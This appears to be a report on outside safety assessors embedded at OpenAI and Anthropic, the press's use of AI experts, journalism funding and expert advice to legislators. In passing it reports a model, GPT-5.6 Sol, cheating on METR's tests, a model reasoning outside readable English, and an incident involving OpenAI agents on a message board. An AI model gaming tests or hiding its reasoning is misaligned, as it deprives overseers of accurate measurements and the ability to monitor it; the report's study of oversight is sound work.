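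METR's assessment at OpenAI has nearly the opposite design. METR can choose what to look for and how, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more than this, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment, of the monitoring system, but not on its scope.

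Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right things. For now, it will not study what OpenAI does with the results. The two organizations intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would partly examine how test results affect the decision to release a model. A thorough test is of little use if the company can ignore a bad result, so the later work may be more valuable than the first six weeks.

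Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training and plans to publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but work done mainly for the developer's own staff is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

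### Do OpenAI's terms keep Altman's promise?

Several AI safety researchers told NPR they worry that OpenAI's new safety program won't be enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI's announcement partly supports her account. In it, the company promises Apollo and Transluce contact with researchers who can provide context, but mentions only models and records when describing METR's access. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

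If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the failure in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that the company had refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report the engineer's account.

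There is a case for requiring confirmation, because a single employee can be mistaken. The rule on unapproved contacts is harder to defend, because an employee with an embarrassing story is unlikely to tell it if the employer has to know about the conversation first. Von Arx's point was that employees alert assessors to things the assessors failed to ask about, which documents selected in advance are less likely to do.

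OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may limit the evidence that Apollo publishes. OpenAI has agreed not to do either just because a finding is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) pointed out that limits on the published evidence could still make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

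OpenAI replied to the critics that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

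Her description seems fair for the subjects the agreements cover, and Apollo's access to training records is more than evaluators have usually had. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and an employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without the company's permission. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to that. Mowshowitz also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can publish findings on Anthropic's safety practices.

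### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors need employees who are willing to talk. Around the beginning of October, six weeks before it signed the agreements, OpenAI gave its staff a reason to be cautious by dismissing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the incident.

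Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was different. For months he had been warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

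OpenAI rejected these accounts. It said an investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and spoke of a "significant breach of trust". It did not say publicly what the information was (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

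Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and it may have good reasons not to describe it. But the employees say that nobody gave them specific reasons either, which would make the accusation difficult to answer.

The effect of the dismissals on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

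An employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with METR, and who does not know exactly what they did wrong, may decide it is safest to say very little. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who follow the rules. The three former employees regarded the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. In their view, the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

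### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both METR and the examiners work on the premises over a period, read internal records and can follow up something unexpected without negotiating a new visit. They can also learn how the institution works in practice, which may differ from what its formal reports describe.

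Scale is one difference. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, welcomed METR's access but said that six people could not audit a frontier AI company (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell expected that six people with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, so some matters would go unreviewed. AI agents could do part of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators' trouble with Sol suggests that this would create other problems.

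Anthropic could fix the shortage of assessors by inviting more of them, but it could not give them a bank examiner's legal powers. In the United States, a bank cannot refuse examination by its regulator, pick a more sympathetic examiner or end the examination because it dislikes the results. The regulator can demand records, order the bank to correct unsafe practices and impose fines. It also examines competing banks under the same laws, so a bank gains little by being less open than its rivals.

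METR has none of these powers at either company. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and negotiated the terms separately, so METR has six people with broad access at one company and a single training run to study at the other. An agreement can require a company to provide access while it lasts, but no law requires either company to renew it on the same terms.

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish its conclusions about Anthropic and object publicly to redactions. Bank regulators generally keep their examination reports confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. But publication is also METR's only way to put pressure on the company. If METR found that Anthropic was neglecting an important safeguard, it could tell the public, but Anthropic could carry on as before. A bank examiner who found an equally serious problem could take it to an agency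 that can order a correction.

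## Expert comment in the press

Most people who hear of an outside assessor's findings probably do so through a journalist, who may summarise the report, interview someone who worked on it or call an expert who had no part in it. Staff of think tanks and evaluation organisations appear in the news in all these ways.

### Why reporters call the same people

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, Reuters Institute, 2019) draws on interviews with British technology journalists about how they found academic sources. A new source takes time to find and may not say anything usable, so reporters on a deadline go back to people who have already given them quick, interesting answers. One journalist said broadcasters in particular stay too long with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Some reporters also reused quotations from other outlets or from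 press releases, so one interview can lead to several appearances.

The interviews were about academics, but the same pressures probably favour think-tank staff even more. Talking to the press is often part of their job, while a professor has to fit it around teaching and research. People who brief legislators also get a lot of practice explaining technical subjects plainly.

Think-tank staff also seem more distant from the companies than many academics do. Brennen and colleagues found that the AI scholars most often in the news tended to have ties to industry, and one journalist complained that "every academic in the field" ended up at Google's DeepMind. But this apparent distance can be misleading. Heather Frase of CSET had tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation before she discussed its risks with reporters. The testing gave her firsthand experience to draw on, but readers would still want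 to know that OpenAI had invited her to do it.

### What fits in a quotation

A quotation works well for stating a judgement and the main reason for it. The view is attributed to a named expert, who can respond to an event within hours, when a report might take months. An expert can also tell a reporter that a company's claim doesn't follow from its evidence, which a reporter without technical training may not notice.

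Press comments seldom have room for the method or the uncertainty. An expert asked about the 2025 laboratory trial with novices could truthfully mention either the lack of a significant advantage or the positive trend, but a reader who saw only one would misunderstand the trial.

The reporter usually chooses which of an expert's sentences to print. Lauren Kahn was surprised by GPT-4's detailed instructions on cyberattacks, but she thought the model wasn't that scary. Quoting only her surprise would have made her sound more alarmed than she was.

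It may also be unclear which system the expert meant. At a March 2026 Reuters Institute event covered in *The AI stories we tell* (2026), Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, criticised reporters for using "AI" as a catch-all term. "AI can't do this yet" might refer to a free chatbot, or to an agent with specialised tools that the speaker tested a year earlier. A report normally names the model and the date of the test, and a reporter could add both to a quotation in half a sentence.

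### Who appears in AI news

The best-known studies of sources in AI news predate ChatGPT, so they are now mostly of historical interest. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics 17%. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

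For their 2019 study, Brennen and colleagues searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in each country. The ten most mentioned scholars in each country received 76.9% of the British mentions and 70% of the American ones. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned.

Academic standing did not explain which scholars the press mentioned most. The ten most cited scholars received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States, and the statistical model showed no relation between citations and mentions. Ties to industry were the best predictor. The scholars with such ties, about 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the mentions. Companies' publicity departments may have brought these scholars to reporters' attention, but companies may also have hired people who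 were already well known. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

It also cannot show how often reporters use think tanks, because everyone in the sample had an academic email address. It counts mentions, and an article can mention a scholar without quoting them.

*Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (Dorn and Morstatter, 2023) examined 66,368 Covid news articles that six American outlets published between January and July 2020. Software identified the quoted speakers and their organisations, then compared the organisations with lists of federal agencies, universities and think tanks. Federal agencies accounted for 60.5% of the matches, universities for 21.6% and think tanks for 17.9%.

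Only 27.6% of the 89,130 pairs of speaker and organisation matched any of the lists, so think tanks accounted for about 5% of all the pairs. The other 72.4% would include companies, hospitals, state governments and any university outside the 400 on the list. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 articles, only 64.7% of the software's pairs were correct. The most common error was recording the news outlet as the speaker's employer.

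An older study that Dorn and Morstatter cite gives a similar figure. In about three weeks of PBS NewsHour programmes from 2006 and 2007, 4.3% of the experts came from think tanks and 13.7% from universities. Breitbart quoted think tanks more often than universities during the pandemic, while the other outlets mostly did the reverse. These figures can't be carried over to AI, because companies hold most of the information about it, whereas in a pandemic government agencies issue the advice that every outlet has to report.

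Most research on AI news since ChatGPT has not counted experts by employer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the chatbot's launch. AI coverage rose tenfold after the launch and centred more on experts and political leaders. The study classified sentences by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning, not experts by employer.

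*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) examined 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024 and found that companies still dominated the coverage. Of the 20 most frequent names, 15 were connected to large technology companies, and the only two individuals were Sam Altman, with 1,070 mentions, and Elon Musk, with 798. OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman during this period, which raised his total, though he was in the news throughout. As in the 2019 study, these are counts of mentions, not quotations.

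The Dutch conference paper *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) comes closest to showing which experts the press quotes on AI. It analyses five newspapers, and its preliminary results show changes in the types of expert they used and in the experts' nationality and gender. No count of the people quoted on AI in 2025 or 2026 has been found, nor any study of AI news that separates think-tank staff from other experts. A useful study would record every quoted speaker's employer and separate think tanks, evaluation organisations and campaign groups, because their staff have different evidence and different reasons to speak.

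### From a measurement to a headline

A summary can change a finding before journalists see it. The 33% in the 2018 study was a share of *sources*, as Brennen and colleagues confirmed a year later, but the Reuters Institute wrote in its public summary that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources. An article that quotes one executive and four critics could count as an article based on industry sources, even though only one of its five sources is from industry.

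Ryazanov and colleagues made a more serious mistake in describing the 2019 study by Brennen and colleagues. They wrote that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, but that share belonged to the ten scholars mentioned most in the media. Their version implies that journalists listen to the scholars whom other researchers value most, which is almost the opposite of what the 2019 study found.

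News coverage of METR's results has been mixed. The headlines below are about METR's November 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and METR's earlier failure to get a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

| METR's finding | Outlet | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace | Scripps News | Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls |
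| Anthropic's pace | ETV Bharat | Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls |
| Anthropic's pace | Infobae (translated) | Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI |
| Sol's time horizon | eWeek | METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules |
| Sol's time horizon | Transformer | GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it |

The three headlines about Anthropic omit the estimate, its range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. All of them contrast the result with calls for a slower pace, including those from Anthropic's own chief executive. That contrast made the result news, but it wasn't what METR had measured. Scripps News gave the caveats further down in its story, but someone who read only the opening might conclude that Anthropic was producing new models in half the time.

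The first two headlines are so alike that both outlets probably used the same agency story. A reader who sees both may think two newsrooms checked the result independently.

The headlines about Sol included the caveat that the model cheated on its tests. Cheating makes a better story than another rise on a chart, so the editors had no reason to leave it out of the headline. Both outlets also write for readers interested in technology. Press coverage is probably most likely to leave out dull qualifications, such as the kind of task or the width of a range.

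A time horizon is also easy to misquote because it means little without its success rate. Even METR's president, Chris Painter, left out the rate when he told senators about tasks that take human experts days, at least in the published account of the hearing.

Evaluators can't control what editors print, but they can give reporters a short statement that is hard to misread. For Sol, they might say, "We estimate that it completes half of software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure." A reporter could still shorten this, but only by deliberately cutting the success rate or the rule on cheating.

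### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

Reporters, like the experts they quote, may have ties to the subject. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays journalists to cover AI, and *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement.

In the Tarbell Center's main programme, fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, according to its *Fellowship* page. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. The centre also pays for individual stories. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* describes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 in six subject areas, including accountability reporting on frontier AI companies.

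Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 received by the centre from 11 funders since 2022. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $2.11 million and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and reporters on AI might well want to quote him.

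The dispute began with an NBC News article by a Tarbell fellow about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. Roush (2025), quoting Semafor in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Tarbell centre had paid the author and that the institute partly funded the centre. By the time the Washington Examiner published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the NBC article disclosed that the centre paid the fellow's salary and that the institute was one of its funders.

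The centre's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that a "strict firewall" separates the funding from what fellows write, and that the centre never directs their coverage, assignments or angles. The centre also said that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its funding mattered.

Readers were entitled to know about the connection, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in discrediting an article critical of it. The institute provided less than 1% of the centre's money, so it is unlikely to have directly influenced one article. But the institute was a party to the story, and a newspaper would normally disclose even a small payment from someone in that position.

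A firewall also can't prevent every kind of influence. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and media, pointed out that the centre has already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. The centre says it selects them for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". These criteria are reasonable, but people who worry about losing control of AI and people who think such worries are exaggerated may disagree about what counts as understanding it. For story grants, the centre also chooses the subject areas and which proposals to fund.

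It would be hard to show that this has changed the overall tone of the news. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify articles published by 12 outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American articles on other subjects were negative more often, at 40.8%. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for the more negative tone. Most of the caution is therefore associated with North American newsrooms' general habit of negative reporting, and a critic of the centre would have to show an additional effect.

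Funders with other views pay for AI journalism too. The Pulitzer Center gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* complains that technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories of human extinction, and calls for reporting on the present effects of AI instead. Fellows must now also plan how to get their findings to policymakers and affected communities. The Pulitzer Center thus regards talk of extinction as serving the companies. OpenAI, however, objected to a reporter whose salary came partly from people who warn of extinction.

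In October 2026, the Tarbell Center pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, this time including grants to whole newsrooms. The first two grants, of $480,000 and $250,000, are for projects at NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. The larger supports a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Disclosure is simple when a fellow writes an article, because the outlet knows the centre paid the fellow's salary. It is less clear whether an NPR news story about OpenAI should mention a grant for an NPR podcast. A reasonable compromise would be a standing notice on NPR's AI coverage, plus a disclosure in any story that features the centre or one of its funders.

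### A disclosure line for an expert

NBC's disclosure concerned the reporter. Experts usually get only a name, a title and an employer, and "a researcher at a non-profit" sounds more independent than the facts may justify. A fair line would cover:

- what the employer does, particularly if it campaigns for a policy that the article discusses;
- any pay, free access or current work the expert or employer has from a company in the story;
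- whether that company could block or edit the findings;
- a funder of the employer, if the funder appears in the story or also pays for the reporting;
- whether the expert tested the system, read the report or is commenting from general knowledge.

This can be short. For Painter's comments on the Anthropic report, it could read: "Painter is president of METR, which wrote the report. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication." For METR's findings on Sol, the last sentence would need to be "OpenAI had to approve the text."

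Few articles would need every item. Listing all 11 of the Tarbell Center's funders under each fellow's work would make the relevant one hard to notice. In the NBC story, the relevant funder was the Future of Life Institute, although its contribution was small. If a fellow quoted the Forecasting Research Institute on when to expect human-level AI, the relevant funder would be Coefficient Giving, which has funded both the fellow's programme and the institute's expert panel.

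The same rule should apply to experts with ties to the companies. Nine of the 12 scholars whom Brennen and colleagues found most often in the news had strong ties to industry. When an article describes one of them only as a professor, its readers know less about that scholar's interests than NBC's readers knew about the reporter's.

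## Advice to legislators and governments

Legislators, unlike newspaper readers, can ask an expert follow-up questions and may turn the expert's proposal into a rule. Experts advise lawmakers and officials by answering consultations, testifying, writing official reports, drafting bills and working in government offices. Consultation replies and testimony are mostly public. Early drafts of bills and conversations between staff usually aren't, so outsiders know least about the advice closest to a law's final text.

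### Replies to consultations

In a consultation, a government body publishes questions or a draft rule and invites written replies. METR lists five such replies to US bodies between June 2023 and March 2025. The last went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) began with evidence on the pace of AI progress. Five years earlier, AI systems could handle only tasks that take a person a few seconds. By early 2025 they could handle tasks that take a person more than 30 minutes, and METR's trend line implied that they would handle month-long tasks within another five years.

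METR then asked the government to help developers protect their models from theft, starting from a scale of security levels that RAND researchers had devised. It also wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to lead work on when and how developers should measure dangerous capabilities, and the government to measure how far developers were automating their own research. METR was more cautious about regulation, asking officials only to "prepare and consider" measures such as compulsory reporting of the largest training runs and outside oversight of safety plans.

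The administration published its plan in July 2025. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and called for highly secure data centres. Both measures were close to METR's requests, but the plan left out compulsory reporting and oversight. METR can claim little credit for the overlap, because the White House had received about 10,000 replies, and Anthropic's also asked for government testing and better security.

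The agency's questions also limit the answers it gets. In January 2026, CAISI asked how to secure AI agents but not whether developers should build them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in its *Agent Security RFI* that one compromised agent can pass harmful inputs to others. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also wanted security standards, but in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* it presented them as a way to get companies and government to use agents sooner.

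### Who testifies, and about what

The leaders of a congressional committee choose the subject of a hearing and invite the witnesses, who submit written statements, speak briefly and answer questions. The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, at which METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, had the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names four other witnesses:

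- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company

Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley.

Painter told the senators about the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, so the roughly 1,200 that used the message board were a minority.

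Live questions let senators probe what a witness knows, but they also encourage short answers. Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly outside English, in ways people couldn't fully follow. This is a good reason to worry about future models, but it doesn't show that people had generally lost the ability to read models' reasoning, since METR relied heavily on what the agents had written for its account of the Hugging Face attack.

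The witnesses also favoured different remedies. Painter wanted more disclosure, while Hobbhahn wanted independent tests throughout a model's development and measures to keep its reasoning readable. Ohm pointed out that criminal law traditionally requires proof of a person's intent, which is difficult when an autonomous system does the damage. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

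Some senators were concerned about China. Joni Ernst said that it would not pause if the United States did, but Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. METR's transcripts could not settle that argument. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

The choice of witnesses can shape the debate at a hearing. In June, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, the security company Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). No witness came from an independent evaluation organisation. Afterwards, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) emphasised what witnesses had said about American leadership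 in AI, while EFF emphasised its own witness's warning about mass surveillance by governments.

Lawmakers depend on these choices because few know the field. Representative Josh Brecheen described one hearing as an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts" (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*). Bernie Sanders chose Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra for a private Senate briefing on 16 September (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton is a pioneer of modern AI, Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. All three have warned of catastrophic risks, so the group did not include a sceptic.

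Witnesses can also try to change the question legislators consider. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers (Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Senators can plan for such an event without first agreeing on how likely it is.

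### Reports that governments commission

Governments sometimes ask a panel of experts to review the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, for example, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. They summarised the research and deliberately made no policy recommendations.

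Other experts can then use the report to support their own recommendations. In its reply on the AI Action Plan, METR quoted the report's statement that developers were using AI to speed up AI development, but that few people had studied the effect on the pace of progress. METR asked the government to measure how far developers were automating their research, which would supply some of the missing data.

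After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed a group to make recommendations. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside assessment.

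Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom had commissioned the group's report, and his office said the law built on its recommendations, which is unusually good evidence of influence. But the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had proposed the whistleblower protections before the group published a draft, so not everything the two texts share came from the group.

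### Who wrote the superintelligence bills

ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes as autonomous AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit it. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

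The wording of the definition determines which systems the law covers. ControlAI's text defines superintelligence by its effects, as a system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. Developers therefore couldn't escape the ban by staying below a particular benchmark score or amount of computing power. But a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it. The bill partly addresses this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that developers might use to create such a system.

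In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill a few days before Sobel's. ControlAI's part in it is less clear, because Miotti wrote that his group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*) but did not say which offices had used it.

*You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), a conservative commentary in Townhall, said key elements of Sanders's bill reportedly came from London and objected that the American sponsors had not initially disclosed this. It relied partly on posts by the newsletter writer Sayer Ji, who in November corrected his own claim that ControlAI had drafted both bills. In *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, Ji (2026) now says that ControlAI wrote the UK bill and only consulted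 on the American one, as TIME had reported. He also acknowledges that Sobel thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons, although neither sponsor's press materials said who wrote the text.

The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, and a sentence in each press release would have addressed it. The sponsors are responsible for the bills regardless of who wrote them.

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these rarely succeed without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. In the United States, Democrats won large majorities that month, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that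 narrower measures might get that many votes. One is compulsory incident reporting to Congress, which is closer to what Painter asked for.

### Advisers inside government

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, examined a fellowship that placed experts in congressional offices at a funder's expense. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, ran the fellowship, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such fellows' salaries. Three senators who led work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

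Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the network's emphasis on human extinction would distract lawmakers from present problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also feared that government licences for advanced AI, which some Open Philanthropy-funded experts supported, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. He said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

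Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. It also argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. A spokesperson for Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators, said that the senator decided his own policy and that senior staff supervised the fellow.

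The evidence on how fellows were selected is mixed. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

Politico showed that the fellows had access and that their work overlapped with their funder's interests, but not that any fellow had changed a bill or a senator's priorities. Congress has not passed a licensing law. In 2024, Schumer and the same three senators published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow it up, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The phrase "took over Washington" therefore exaggerated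 the fellows' influence, though they may have affected which risks senators discussed.

Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had grown because Congress had too few staff with technical knowledge. Zwetsloot hoped that permanent experts in government would eventually make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

Experts also move between government and the organisations that advise it. Jason Matheny led CSET, worked in the Biden White House and then ran RAND. Painter was once a fellow at the Defense Department's AI centre, according to his METR biography, *Chris Painter*. CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules* (2026) lists him as METR's president and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

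In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly its reporting requirements. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. The order, signed that October, required companies to report very large training runs and their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in 2024, and METR sent comments.

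Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can use one to put expert advice into effect quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Two months later, METR suggested that the new administration consider compulsory reporting, which the previous administration had already ordered.

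### The case for fewer rules

Think tanks that favour lighter regulation use the same channels and have had similar trouble getting their proposals passed into law. In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which Congress would stop states from passing new AI laws.

Thierer argued that a patchwork of state rules would cost small developers more than large ones, which can afford the lawyers. He thought existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already covered many of the harms, and that Congress needed time to learn where the gaps were. Supporters added that conflicting rules would slow American companies in competing with China.

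A year later, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Thierer testified in favour of a moratorium that month. Critics objected that Congress would be removing state protections without replacing them with a federal law, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of state regulation part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

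The argument about small developers is most persuasive against rules that apply to everyone who builds or uses AI, and much less persuasive against a law like SB 53, which puts most of its duties on the largest companies. The strength of the argument about gaps depends on the harm. Fraud law already covers someone who uses AI to deceive customers. It is less clear how existing law applies to the Hugging Face attack, and Liu reported that Ohm told the news site Tech Policy Press to expect "a lot of confusing case law".

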